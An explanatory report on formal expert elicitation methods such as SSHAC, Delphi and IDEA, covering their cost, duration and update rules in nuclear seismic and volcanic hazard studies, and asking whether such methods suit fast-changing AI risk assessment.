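# Can formal expert elicitation keep pace with AI model releases?

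## What is a formal expert elicitation, and why propose one for AI?

Formal expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining experts' probability judgments about quantities that nobody can measure directly. Organisations use it when they must make a critical decision but data are absent or uninformative, according to *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2022). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a version of it to estimate how hard an earthquake might shake a reactor. Ecologists use it for threatened species, and health economists use it for treatments with little trial data. More recently, a few researchers have tried using it to assess the risks of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

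### Probabilities, percentiles and polls

*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* distinguishes between asking experts for the probability of an event and asking them for the value of a variable that could in principle be measured. For example, a reef manager might want to know on how many days next year the water at a certain reef will be warmer than 28°C. An expert might give 20, 45 and 80 days as her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. This means she sees a 5% chance of fewer than 20 days, a 5% chance of more than 80, and equal chances that the true figure is above or below 45. These percentiles roughly describe a probability distribution. In *EXPLICIT*, Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2017) likewise define elicitation as encoding an expert's opinion about a quantity, including the uncertainty, as a distribution.

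An opinion poll differs from an elicitation because it measures opinions themselves. If a pollster asks a thousand marine biologists whether warming worries them and 83 per cent say yes, that figure describes the biologists, and no temperature reading could prove it wrong. The reef expert's answer can be checked against temperature readings. If the thermometer records 110 days, the truth fell outside her range. If that happens to her often, she is overconfident, or badly calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities don't match how often the events occur. A pollster also wants a representative sample and seldom needs anyone's reasons, whereas an elicitor picks people for what they know and records their reasons.

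Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, insist on this discipline because decision-makers often treat expert judgments no differently from data. They object to the verbal grades, from "Very Good" to "Very Poor", that experts usually use to report on the Great Barrier Reef. Critics find such grades vague, and two experts can agree on "Poor" with different numbers in mind. They also think consulting the leading authority is not enough because, they report, experience and reputation in many fields do not correlate with the ability to turn knowledge into good estimates under uncertainty. In their study, 76 people estimated 14 future quantities on the reef, and the pooled judgments of randomly formed groups almost always outperformed those of individuals.

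### The SSHAC process

The most demanding tradition of this kind began after two landmark studies in the 1980s produced significantly different estimates of the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. Both had relied on experts. The NRC, the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute (the utilities' research body) then sponsored a Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to work out how to run such studies. The committee deliberated for four years, and the NRC issued its report in 1997. The current rules for new studies are in the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (October 2018).

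A SSHAC study typically produces a set of curves showing how often per year ground shaking at a site is expected to exceed each strength. Computing them requires a model of the earthquake sources (where they lie, and how large and frequent their earthquakes are) and a model of how shaking travels from source to site. Competent seismologists disagree about both models, and the process is meant to reflect that disagreement accurately in the stated uncertainty.

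The NRC accepts something as a SSHAC study only if it has five features:

1. Every participant has a defined role, with stated responsibilities.
2. The team objectively evaluates all the data, models and methods that could bear on the hazard.
3. The team integrates what it has learned into models that carry both a best estimate and the uncertainty around it.
4. The documentation is full enough for an outsider to reproduce the hazard calculation.
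5. An independent panel reviews the work throughout, and not only at its end. This is participatory peer review.

Evaluation, integration and documentation are also the three phases of the work. During evaluation, a technical integration team collects the evidence and hears from outside experts in two roles. A resource expert explains a dataset impartially, including its flaws. A proponent expert argues for a particular model and must defend it under challenge. The team's own members act as judges. A member who has built a competing model can temporarily argue for it, as long as everyone present knows, but must then return to judging. Some members who did this were willing to propose that the study leave out their own model.

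In the integration phase, the team builds a logic tree. The branches at each fork are alternative models or parameter values, and the team weights each branch by how much credence it gives it. The analyst runs the calculation along the branches to get a weighted spread of hazard curves instead of a single one. The team must then justify in writing its weights and any model it left out.

The goal is to capture the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is its outer limits. Because the interpretations must be technically defensible, a team may not give an idea it considers indefensible a token weight on the tree just to look inclusive. The NRC also worries about too narrow a range, since people tend to underestimate their uncertainty and the published models together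 may not cover everything that could be true.

The NRC concedes that no quantitative test can show that a study has succeeded, and adds that if there were such a test, nobody would need the study. Confidence has to come from how the work was conducted and from the review panel's endorsement, and the NRC calls this confidence "regulatory assurance". A study can earn a high degree of regulatory assurance and still be wrong about the ground, and the regulator remains free to reject it.

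The study therefore depends heavily on the panel. Its members review the project plan, attend the workshops, comment in writing after each one, and question the team about its preliminary models. At the end they issue a closure letter, without which the peer review is incomplete. They judge whether the team considered what it should have and justified what it did, not whether they agree with the models. The NRC wants them involved from the start because a reviewer who spots a serious omission only in the final report may force the team to repeat almost the whole study.

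"Elicitation" may not be the right word for the SSHAC process. The NRC describes it as a structured approach to eliciting judgments, but also contrasts it with classical elicitation, which assumes that experts already have the answers and the interviewer only has to draw them out. Experts in a SSHAC study are supposed to learn and change their minds, and some of the precautions are meant to keep them able to do so. For instance, the NRC suggests showing the team early hazard results only as ratios to a reference case, because an expert who has seen an actual figure for the site may anchor on it and adjust too little when new evidence comes in.

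All five features are compulsory at each of the four levels. What changes is the number of people and how much they interact.

| Level | Who does the work | Contact with outside experts | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About two integrators | Little or none; the team works mainly from the literature | About two reviewers, who comment as the work proceeds |
| 2 | A small team | Individual calls, meetings or emails | Two or more reviewers, who also see a preliminary model and trial results |
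| 3 | Teams of five or more | Two workshops with resource and proponent experts | Ideally five reviewers, who question the team at a third workshop and attend a briefing on the final models |
| 4 | Five to ten separate experts, or four to six small teams, for each model | As at Level 3 | As at Level 3 |

A Level 3 team develops one logic tree through debate, and its members take joint responsibility for it. At Level 4, each expert or small team builds a separate tree, and a facilitator combines the trees, often with equal weights. The NRC treats the two levels as equal in regulatory assurance. Effort, cost and assurance all rise sharply from Level 2 to Level 3. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the NRC had operators reassess their sites, and by 2018 every American nuclear power plant had a Level 3 study behind it. In the NRC's view, many, if not most, seismic hazard studies would not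 qualify even for Level 1.

### Delphi and IDEA

Most elicitations are much lighter. One of the oldest designs is the Delphi study, which dates to work Dalkey and Helmer published in 1963. Experts answer a set of questions separately, the organisers send round an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers in a further round. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on using language models in such studies, lists iterative rounds, anonymised feedback and controlled interaction as the core principles.

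The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi named for its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Each expert first looks into the question alone and gives a private estimate, commonly as four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident the expert is that the truth lies between the two bounds. The facilitator then shows everyone how the estimates compare and leads a discussion. Hemming and colleagues use the discussion to find out whether people have read the question differently and to share evidence and reasoning, not to reach agreement. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically. The whole process can happen remotely. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* lists conservation, intelligence analysis, biosecurity and the replicability of research among the fields where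 its authors have used IDEA.

Neither design requires a review panel that follows the work from beginning to end, or a team that must account for every relevant model in the literature. Their numbers are not known to be worse as a result. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* reviewed the available choices of method and found a lack of empirical evidence for the recommendations on almost all of them. It is safer to claim that a SSHAC study lets an outsider trace how the experts reached their result than that it produces better numbers.

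### Why researchers propose elicitation for AI

AI developers already test their models' capabilities before release, such as whether a model can solve a security puzzle or answer a virologist's question. A regulator, or a developer deciding whether to release a model, also wants to know things like how much more likely a criminal gang is to succeed with it. No gang has used the model before release, so there is no success rate to observe. Data are still poor afterwards because criminals do not publish their failures and victims may never learn what tools the criminals used. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) turn to experts because of this shortage of data on realised harm, and cite the nuclear industry as precedent. Some feared harms, such as a loss of control over an AI system, have no past cases to study.

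An earlier pilot, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), shows what such a question looks like. It concerned a cybercrime group that uses targeted emails to get into a large American company and then has to create and deploy malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of managing the malware step unaided at 25 per cent. The organisers showed cybersecurity experts a task from Cybench, a collection of 40 hacking puzzles, and told them to suppose it was the hardest one a language model could solve. They then asked for the group's chance of success with that model's help. They did this for five tasks of increasing difficulty, using the IDEA protocol. The experts' estimates were 30 to 35 per cent for the language models of the time and 40 to 65 per cent for a model that had mastered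 the benchmark.

Those figures deserve very little weight, because only seven experts answered for every task and the organisers had to discard the answers of two who had misread the question. The disagreement between the two groups of experts is more instructive. One group reasoned that many gangs lack technical skill, so a model able to solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. The other gave lower numbers on the same evidence because it thought real malware work is less tidy than solving puzzles. Averaging the two groups' estimates hides this dispute, but a benchmark score alone would not have revealed it either. The paper suggests that the largest uncertainty about AI risk may be which measurements are relevant to the real world.

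The later methodology extends the approach to a whole chain of events. It breaks a risk into how often attackers try, how likely they are to get through each step, and how much damage follows. Experts give a best guess and an interval for each parameter, and a simulation combines them into a statement such as "if a model scores above a certain mark, we can be 90 per cent confident that expected damage will exceed a billion dollars a year". A regulator could compare such a number with a limit, as the US aviation authority does when it requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The method takes experts a lot of work. In the companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), one ransomware scenario had ten risk factors and five benchmark tasks for each, so every expert had to give 50 sets of estimates, with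 reasons.

Experiments are unlikely to replace expert judgment entirely. In an uplift study, researchers compare how people perform a task with and without a model's help. The researchers who ran the pilot want more of these studies, and they expect evaluations to take over part of the work that experts now do. But the participants in an uplift study are volunteers working on a substitute task, so someone still has to judge how far the results apply to real criminals attacking a defended company.

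These AI studies follow IDEA, and none is a SSHAC study at any level. The NRC thinks the SSHAC process would suit other natural hazards, such as tsunamis and volcanoes, but in 2018 it judged that practitioners had too little experience with those hazards to write detailed guidelines. Practitioners have even less experience with AI.

The larger difficulty is time, because the most rigorous forms of elicitation were developed for hazards that change over millennia. The NRC calls a SSHAC study a "snapshot in time", but the faults beneath a reactor change little from one decade to the next, and the study becomes outdated when new data or better theory about them emerges. AI developers often replace a model within months, and its successor can have capabilities that the experts never considered. By the time a review panel signed its closure letter on one model, most users could easily have moved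 on to another.

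## How long did the seismic and repository studies take, and what did they cost?

The formal meetings of a Level 3 SSHAC study take only four to seven working weeks in total. The rest of the time goes to compiling data, building models, running trial calculations, writing, and finding dates when everyone is free. The NRC describes all these steps in detail, but when it compares the cost and duration of the four levels, it ranks them in words, without giving figures in dollars or months.

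### The record of cost and duration

The ranking and the main reasons for it are as follows.

| Level | Cost | Duration | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lowest | Shortest | Few participants, and little or no contact with outside experts |
| 2 | Somewhat above Level 1 | Slightly longer than Level 1 | Individual contact with outside experts, whose schedules the project cannot control |
| 3 | Significantly above Level 2 | Significantly longer than Level 2 | More people and contracts, travel, workshops, briefings, repeated hazard calculations, clashing schedules |
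| 4 | Comparable to Level 3, with dearer working meetings | Similar to Level 3 or longer | A facilitator has to meet each expert or small team separately |

The NRC calls these descriptions subjective and says they rest on experience. Some of that experience belongs to the people who prepared the 2018 guidelines. Two of the six, the consultant Kevin Coppersmith and Julian Bommer of Imperial College London, also wrote several of the project papers cited below. There is little reason to doubt the order of the levels, but a sponsor cannot tell from it whether Level 3 costs twice or ten times as much as Level 2.

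Some dates are available for individual projects. Coppersmith and Perman (1996) reported on the risk that a volcano would disrupt a proposed repository for high-level nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. In 2012 the NRC published a regional model of earthquake sources for the central and eastern United States. Coppersmith, Bommer and colleagues (2013) described a seismic hazard analysis, then in progress, that applied the SSHAC Level 3 process to the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State. The Idaho National Laboratory (2019) issued a work plan for a study of its own site.

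| Study | Process | What it covered | Date on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain volcanic study | Ten experts with separate models | One proposed repository | Report dated June 1996 |
| Central and eastern US source model | Level 3 | The country east of the Rocky Mountains | Published 2012 |
| Hanford | Level 3 | Several Hanford facilities and a nearby power plant | Under way in August 2013 |
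| Idaho National Laboratory | Level 3 | The whole laboratory site | Work plan dated May 2019 |

Each date marks a single point in a project, so none of the rows gives a duration. The dates available for the later update of the Yucca Mountain study allow a rough estimate. The Department of Energy's catalogue entry for *The Yucca Mountain probabilistic volcanic hazard analysis project* also lists a September 2005 technical report on the update, and an Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) biography of Coppersmith gives 2008 as the year of completion. The update therefore seems to have taken more than two years, perhaps with interruptions.

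The original volcanic study involved seven group events, plus elicitation interviews, written summaries of those interviews, and revisions. Ten experts, some from the Yucca Mountain project and some from outside it, estimated the annual frequency at which magma would break into the repository over the next 10,000 years. Coppersmith and Perman list four workshops: one on data needs, one on alternative hazard models, one on elicitation training and rival interpretations, and one on the experts' preliminary assessments. The programme also included two field trips to nearby volcanic sites and a further interactive meeting. The process produced a separate logic tree for each expert, and the team combined the ten sets of results.

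None of this includes the geological research, which should be counted separately from the cost of elicitation. Coppersmith reports in *Development of Volcanic Hazard Analysis Methodologies for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* that geologists had studied volcanism around the site for two decades before the panel met. The panel's results then helped direct another ten years of fieldwork and geophysical surveys, and the update drew on drilling, geochemical analyses and high-resolution aerial magnetic surveys. A budget that combines drilling with interviews reveals little about what the judgments cost. The same caution applies to Hanford, where Coppersmith and colleagues report that new data were collected alongside the hazard study to reduce the uncertainty in its key inputs.

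The NRC distinguishes between compiling existing data, which every SSHAC study has to do, and collecting new data, which the process does not require. Collection includes work such as drilling boreholes, dating old deposits or installing instruments, and the sponsor decides whether to pay for it. The NRC would use expert judgment in place of new data only where the project cannot obtain the values within its time and budget, not simply to save money. New measurements do not always reduce the estimated uncertainty, because they sometimes show that the earlier estimate was too low.

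### From the project plan to the closure letter

A Level 3 study starts with choosing the level and writing a project plan. The project manager and the project technical integrator, who leads the scientific side, typically write the plan for the sponsor. It lists every activity, its prerequisites, the later work that will use its results, and its schedule. The NRC wants the approved plan to stay fixed unless significant new information affects the timing or resources.

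The project recruits participants in stages, and each one needs a contract. The sponsor picks the manager, who picks the technical integrator. Those two choose a lead for each of the two integration teams, one working on earthquake sources and the other on ground motion, and the leads choose their members. The manager also selects the chair of the review panel and works with the chair to find the other reviewers. With more than five people in each team, four to seven reviewers, a database manager and a hazard analyst, about twenty people hold continuing roles before the project invites any outside experts.

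Data compilation begins as soon as the sponsor authorises the project. The sources include journals, public archives, records from private exploration companies and unpublished reports. Meanwhile the teams hold their first working meetings, where they identify the issues that matter most to the hazard and choose the experts whose datasets they need to hear about. These meetings have to take place well ahead of the first workshop because the review panel must see the list of proposed speakers, and the NRC notes that these experts are usually very busy.

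Workshop 1 covers significant issues and available data. In the NRC's example, the earthquake-source team meets from Monday to Wednesday and the ground-motion team from Wednesday to Friday, with a joint session on Wednesday. The hazard analyst may show early trial results so that the teams can concentrate on data likely to change the outcome. Resource experts then present their datasets. After each workshop, the team leads must answer the review panel's comments in writing.

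Workshop 2 covers competing models and methods. The teams need the results of the first workshop to assess how well the available data support each model. Beforehand, they hold at least one more working meeting to review the models in circulation and decide which proponents to invite. Speakers who disagree on an issue should appear one after another where possible, and the team lead presses them on how their disagreement would affect the hazard estimate. Around this time, the database manager releases an interim database for building models.

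The most intensive work probably comes between the second and third workshops. The NRC says it is very rarely enough for a team to pick a few published models and assign weights to them. The literature almost never contains adequate earthquake-source models for the exact location, and published ground-motion equations usually need adjusting for local conditions. So the teams build new models, often in subgroups, and then need time to fit the parts together, since every member has to understand and endorse the whole.

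The models also have to be complete enough to run. The team writes a hazard input document, which lists the branches, weights and data files without the arguments for them. Team members should check the document before passing it to the hazard analyst, so that the analyst does not have to guess what they meant.

The size of the logic tree determines how long the calculation takes. If every branch at one fork can combine with every branch at the next, the number of combinations is found by multiplying the number of branches at each fork. Five forks with four branches each give 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations, and ten such forks give more than a million. The NRC reports that PEGASOS, a Level 4 study for Swiss nuclear power plants, ended with 10²⁶ combinations. Level 4 trees tend to grow this way because the experts' separate trees usually differ in structure. Long run times during the project limit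 how many trial calculations the teams and reviewers can learn from.

At Workshop 3, the reviewers question the teams about the trial results. The calculations show which branches change the hazard estimate and which contribute most to its uncertainty, so the teams know where to focus their remaining work. The teams can still change anything. Significant changes may require another round of calculations and feedback, and the NRC suggests that large regional studies may benefit from more than one round in any case.

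The teams then settle the final models in at least one working meeting. Once the team leads deliver the final input document to the analyst, the models can no longer change. A briefing for the reviewers comes next and can take several days. It adds a meeting to the schedule but can save time, because reviewers who already understand the final models tend to raise fewer objections to the draft report.

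That report takes a lot of work. It has to justify the logic tree and cover the data the teams considered, including what they did not use, so that someone reading it years later should be able to tell what the experts knew at the time. The review panel comments on the draft, the project team replies to every comment, and the panel then examines the revised version. One round of comments is typically enough, but if the panel is not satisfied, the project must hold another before the panel can issue its closure letter.

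A sponsor who needs a licence still has to wait for the regulator's review. The NRC considers it highly unlikely that a regulator would reject a properly conducted study, but the regulator may accept it only with exceptions. Regulators can shorten this review by observing the workshops, where they see how the teams reach their conclusions and can raise concerns at the end of each day.

Publication can add to the delay. *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (Kammerer and Ake, 2012) summarizes lessons from the studies that followed the original SSHAC report. Kammerer and Ake completed the manuscript in May 2011, and the NRC published it eleven months later, in April 2012. The 2018 guidelines were published in the month they were completed. Both are guidance documents, not hazard studies, so the 2012 delay shows only how long a finished manuscript can wait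 for publication.

### What money can shorten

The four to seven weeks of meetings are the sum of the workshops and the working meetings. A Level 3 study needs at least three workshops of three to five days each, or 9 to 15 days. The NRC suggests at least four working meetings of the same length, which add 12 to 20 days. The total is 21 to 35 days, plus the reviewers' briefing. Many participants would attend for fewer days, since the two teams share the workshop days between them.

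So shortening the meetings would save little time, and holding them closer together would save more. Three workshops, four working meetings and a briefing make eight events with seven gaps between them. As an illustration, gaps of one month would add seven months, and gaps of two months would add fourteen. Planning and recruitment before the first event, and writing and review after the last, take additional time.

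Money can shorten some of the gaps, most clearly by buying faster computers. When a logic tree is too large to run in reasonable time, the NRC recommends adding computing power, such as parallel processors, rather than cutting the tree down. A project can cut the tree by "pruning" branches with little influence or "pinching" similar branches together, but the experts may then no longer recognise the model as their own. Simplifying the calculations for distant earthquake sources is less harmful, provided the analyst first checks that it doesn't change the result.

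A sponsor can also pay for staff to do routine work for the experts. For example, a database specialist can attend a working meeting and overlay geological maps while the team discusses them. A sponsor can pay outside experts too. In a Level 2 study, these experts must confirm in writing that the team recorded their views accurately, and the NRC has found that they are more likely to complete the exchange if they are paid.

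More money can speed up only some field data collection. A sponsor can hire more crews and drill several boreholes at once, but after installing a seismometer it still has to wait for an earthquake. The NRC therefore wants any new data collection to be identified early and finished by Workshop 3 if possible, and certainly before the teams finalise their models. If nobody notices a gap until later, the project must delay its final models or do without the missing data.

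Scheduling the experts is harder. The NRC says Level 3 and Level 4 studies take as long as they do partly because schedules are difficult to synchronise. All team members should attend their working meetings, and anyone who cannot give enough time may have to leave the project. A higher fee may persuade an expert to put other work aside, but it does not increase the number of people who know both the region's geology and the SSHAC rules.

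That pool is small. The NRC describes the specialist communities as close-knit and expects reviewers and team members to know one another already, perhaps from joint projects. Sponsors may have to compete for the same few people, as Coppersmith's record suggests. He facilitated both Yucca Mountain volcanic studies. The EPRI biography says he also led the earthquake-source team for a Level 3 study at Thyspunt, a proposed nuclear site in South Africa, while serving on the review panel of another for the Canadian utility BC Hydro.

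The guidelines make some allowances for busy schedules. A project may set a quorum for its review panel, as long as reviewers with the relevant expertise attend each workshop. If the proponent of an important model cannot attend, the team lead can present it instead. Teams can handle much of the remaining business in calls and webinars. The project can therefore continue when one person is away, but most of the team still has to gather several times.

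The steps also have to be done in order, which limits how much a study can be sped up. The hazard analyst cannot test a preliminary model until it is built, and the reviewers cannot challenge the results until the analyst produces them. Extra staff may speed up an individual step, but the next one still has to wait for it. Skipping the trial calculations would save time, but the experts would not learn which of their choices mattered, and the NRC treats that feedback as essential.

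Level 4 depends even more on one person's schedule, because the facilitator meets each expert separately for two to three days. With ten experts, one round would take 20 to 30 days of the facilitator's time, compared with three to five days for a whole-team Level 3 working meeting. Splitting the interviews among several facilitators would be risky, because each expert must receive the same information, and an answer that matters to one expert may matter to all of them. Most nuclear sponsors have understandably come to prefer Level 3, since the NRC credits Level 4 with no more assurance.

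A sponsor in a hurry can choose a lower level. For an ordinary building that attracts little public concern, the NRC thinks low cost and a short schedule will probably matter most. For a new nuclear plant in a geologically complicated area, it expects the sponsor to value review and transparency more highly. There is also a middle course, since a Level 2 project can add a workshop, enlarge its team or let a reviewer observe its meetings. Each addition raises the regulator's confidence and takes some of the saved time and money back. (Whether a higher level also produces more accurate estimates is a separate question.)

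Part of the saving from a lower-level study may disappear after the study ends. The NRC expects regulators to spend longer reviewing such a study if it covers a safety-critical facility, and expects the sponsor to have more to prove. Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (probabilistic seismic hazard analyses), therefore recommended that sponsors choose the level together with the regulator. The sponsor pays for the study and has the final say, but a quick study won't help it if the regulator refuses to use the results.

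### One study for many sites

Sponsors can also reduce the cost per site by sharing the work. Sites in the same region face many of the same earthquakes, so separate studies would each compile the same earthquake catalogue and build much the same models. According to the US Geological Survey's summary of work by Hanks and colleagues, the original SSHAC guidelines did not distinguish between a study of one site and a study of a region. The NRC now treats the choice between a site study and a regional study as one of two decisions to make at the outset, along with the choice of level.

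It describes two ways to organise a regional study. In a phased study, the experts build a general model for the whole region at Level 3 or 4, and later studies, perhaps at Level 2, adapt it to local conditions at each site. This requires the least time and money at first. In an integrated study, the experts assess several known sites together and include the local details in the model from the start. This costs more at first and may take longer, but the results are ready for use at every site the study covered.

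In the phased design, *n* sites share a regional model that costs *S*, and each site needs a local adaptation that costs *r*, so the cost per site is *S*/*n* + *r*. Sharing saves money when this is less than *F*, the cost of a full study for a single site. As an invented example, suppose the regional model costs 3*F* and each adaptation costs 0.25*F*. The cost per site would then be 1.75*F* with two sites, *F* with four and 0.55*F* with ten. The cost per site never falls below *r*, however many sites join, so sharing saves the most when little local work remains.

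*Use of the SSHAC methodology within regulated environments* (Bommer and Coppersmith, 2012) presents a shared study as a cost-effective approach for multiple sites. The NRC relies on their work when it predicts that a shared study would save considerable time and money compared with a series of separate high-level studies, but it doesn't estimate how much. Bommer and Coppersmith also helped write the guidelines that cite them, so this is not independent confirmation. The reasoning is still plausible for sites that share earthquake sources. The NRC also expects consistent models to be easier for a regulator to review, and a shared study to make better use of the few available experts.

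American nuclear plants already rely heavily on shared seismic hazard studies. Three operating plants in the western United States have their own studies, while the others use regional work for the centre and east of the country. At Hanford, according to Coppersmith and colleagues, the Department of Energy jointly sponsored a study with Energy Northwest, the utility that owns the Columbia Generating Station, to serve both the department's facilities and the utility's reactor. The BC Hydro study covered 41 sites in British Columbia.

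A regional model saves time mostly for later sites. Its first users still have to wait for a complete Level 3 or Level 4 study, with its workshops, trial calculations and reviews, and a large region may need extra rounds of feedback. Once the model exists, another site in the region may need only a Level 2 adaptation.

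## When does new evidence make a finished study out of date?

New evidence about earthquakes and volcanoes appears every year, but much of it barely changes hazard estimates. A sponsor who repeated a Level 3 study after every new paper would never finish, but without any later review, a reactor might keep running on the basis of a mistaken estimate. The NRC's 2018 guidelines include a procedure for deciding when to act on new evidence, and the US Department of Energy (DOE) sets a deadline for its own nuclear facilities to check their estimates. Neither agency gives a numerical threshold for an important change.

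### The NRC's update procedure

A SSHAC study is a snapshot in time, as the NRC puts it, and it can go out of date without anyone taking a new measurement. For example, seismologists might find a better way to convert the magnitudes in old earthquake records to the modern scale. That could change the models' estimates of how often earthquakes of each size occur.

The procedure starts with a Level 1 study, the lightest kind, even if the study under review is Level 3 or 4. A small team reviews the evidence that has appeared since the original study and recalculates the hazard. This produces a current, documented and peer-reviewed estimate to compare with the old one. If a site has no Level 3 or 4 study, the sponsor skips this step and commissions a full study, which is required anyway.

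The evaluators then compare the old study with the new one on six factors:

1. Data, models and methods: what has appeared or changed since the original study.
2. Inputs: whether those changes would alter the models of earthquake sources or ground motion, including their treatment of uncertainty.
3. Hazard results: whether the mean hazard has changed significantly. For nuclear plants, the comparison typically covers shaking with a yearly chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.
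4. Technical bases: whether the arguments behind the inputs have changed, even if the calculated hazard has not.
5. Design basis: how the new mean hazard compares with the shaking that engineers designed the plant to withstand.
6. Risk: whether the new hazard would push the plant's calculated risk past its target.

The fourth factor means that a study can need updating even when its answer hasn't changed. Suppose new evidence shows that one fault can produce larger earthquakes than the team thought, while another moves less often. The two changes might cancel out in the mean hazard, but the original report's reasons for that number would now be wrong, and regulatory assurance depends on those reasons.

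The comparison leads to one of five outcomes.

| Outcome | When it applies | What the sponsor does |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | Many elements of the model need changing, or the changes have a large effect on the hazard or the study's defensibility | Commissions a new Level 3 or 4 study |
| Revise | A few elements need changing and the rest remain defensible | Runs a Level 2 or 3 process on those elements |
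| Refine | A regional study needs local detail for one site | Runs a Level 2 or 3 process on the local detail |
| Correct | The documentation contains a nontechnical error | Corrects and documents it, with no SSHAC process |
| No update | The study still captures the center, body and range of defensible interpretations | Keeps using it |

A revision can be much smaller than the original study. If the only significant new evidence is a longer earthquake catalogue, the team can revise the part of the model that uses the catalogue and keep the rest, though it still has to check how the change affects the other parts. For a regional study, the NRC recommends revising the regional model if the new information affects several sites, but a refinement may be enough if it affects only one.

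The evaluators decide what counts as significant. The NRC admits that this takes considerable expert judgment and that "there are no explicit rules" for such decisions. One team could therefore call a 20% rise in the hazard significant while another dismissed it. A fixed percentage would be easier to apply but hard to defend, because the same rise could matter a great deal at a plant close to its risk limit and very little at one with a wide margin.

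Leaving the question open is also risky, because the sponsor who would pay for a new study has a reason to conclude that none is needed. The NRC's main safeguard is a documented evaluation that outsiders can inspect. It also wants the plant's owner and the regulator to agree on the risk targets, preferably before the evaluation begins, so that it is harder to choose a convenient target after seeing the results.

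### The ten-year review and the Idaho criteria

DOE Order 420.1C requires the department's nuclear facilities to review their natural hazard assessments at least every ten years, whether or not anyone has noticed new evidence. This works as a trigger rule, a condition written in advance that starts an update, although here it only requires the facility to check whether an update is needed.

An independent panel at the Idaho National Laboratory worked out how a facility could carry out that check. The standards behind DOE's order shared general criteria, but none gave steps for judging whether new information was significant. They also covered only the hazard, but safety also depends on the facility's strength. Kammerer, Coppersmith and colleagues (2015) therefore proposed seven criteria in *Proposed Risk-Informed Seismic Hazard Periodic Reevaluation Methodology*. The first four came from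 DOE's existing standard.

Those four cover new data, models and methods; changes to the inputs; changes to the technical bases; and changes to the calculated hazard. A facility applies them in sequence, using evidence from a Level 1 or 2 study. If there is nothing new, the existing study stays in place and the ten-year clock restarts. The same happens if the new material doesn't justify changing the inputs, or if neither the calculated hazard nor the reasoning behind it has changed significantly. But if the old study is too poorly documented for a comparison, the evaluators have to answer "yes" to all four, so the review continues.

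The panel added three criteria to cover the facility itself. The fifth compares the new hazard with the ground motion in the facility's original design. The sixth makes a similar comparison with the ground motion that current standards would prescribe for a new facility. The seventh compares the facility's estimated risk with its safety objectives.

To see how the design comparison works, take a facility in the highest of the three design categories that the panel considered. Its target is an unacceptable failure no more than once in 100,000 years on average. Engineers don't design it for shaking that rare, because a well-built structure can survive more than its design strictly requires. The standard relates the two frequencies by

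*H* = *R* × *P*,

where *P* is the target frequency of failure, *R* is a ratio that allows for the extra strength, and *H* is the yearly frequency of the design shaking. With *P* at 1 in 100,000 and *R* at 10, the engineers design for shaking expected once in 10,000 years. In the lowest of the three categories, *P* is 1 in 10,000 and *R* is 4, so they design for shaking expected once in 2,500 years. The panel cautions that the ratios for the two lower categories came from limited information.

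A facility can therefore have an outdated hazard study and still be safe. If the estimated shaking has increased but a fresh assessment shows that the building still meets its target, it may not need strengthening. Kammerer and colleagues call their method "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based", meaning that evaluators don't rely on the risk estimate alone but also look at which accidents contribute most to the risk and why.

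They also rule out using the results of a Level 1 or 2 study to design a facility or assess its safety. Such a study shows whether the old one is still usable, but it is not itself an update and cannot replace the old one. A facility that needs a new licensing basis or modifications still needs a Level 3 study.

The NRC's six factors from 2018 closely resemble these seven criteria, but the two lists are not independent, since Coppersmith sat on the Idaho panel and then helped prepare the NRC guidelines. Both documents came after the best-documented update of an expert elicitation, at Yucca Mountain, so DOE had to decide without them.

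### The buried volcanoes at Yucca Mountain

The original panel estimated that magma had a mean chance of 1.6 in 100 million a year of breaking into the repository, according to *Update to the Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis, Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, by Coppersmith, Jenni and colleagues. Over 10,000 years, that is about a 1 in 6,000 chance. The experts were very uncertain, and their combined distribution ran from roughly 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 10 million a year.

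The mean estimate was close to a regulatory threshold. DOE's *Yucca Mountain Repository SAR*, the safety analysis in its licence application, had to identify events with more than 1 chance in 10,000 of occurring over 10,000 years, or 1 in 100 million a year, and these included volcanic activity. A fall of more than about three-eighths would have taken the mean below the threshold. An increase would have kept volcanic activity on the list, but would still have mattered because the safety analysis weights the radiation dose from each kind of event by its probability.

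The estimate depended on how many volcanoes had formed nearby and where. Few are known. Hinze, Marsh and colleagues report that the most recent, Lathrop Wells, erupted about 80,000 years ago, about 20 kilometres south of the site. Others may lie under the sand and gravel that fill the valleys. Volcanic basalt can disturb the local magnetic field, so an aircraft carrying a magnetic sensor can detect places where a volcano might be buried.

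By 2003, surveys of this kind suggested that up to twelve undetected volcanoes might lie south and west of the mountain. *Volcanic Hazard Assessment at the Proposed Yucca Mountain High-Level Radioactive Waste Repository* (Perry, 2003) reported sensitivity studies, which repeat a calculation with one input changed to see how much the result changes. Adding the possible volcanoes raised the hazard by as much as 40%, which would increase the 1996 mean from 1.6 to about 2.2 in 100 million a year. Perry considered this insignificant because most previous estimates lay between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million, a hundredfold range.

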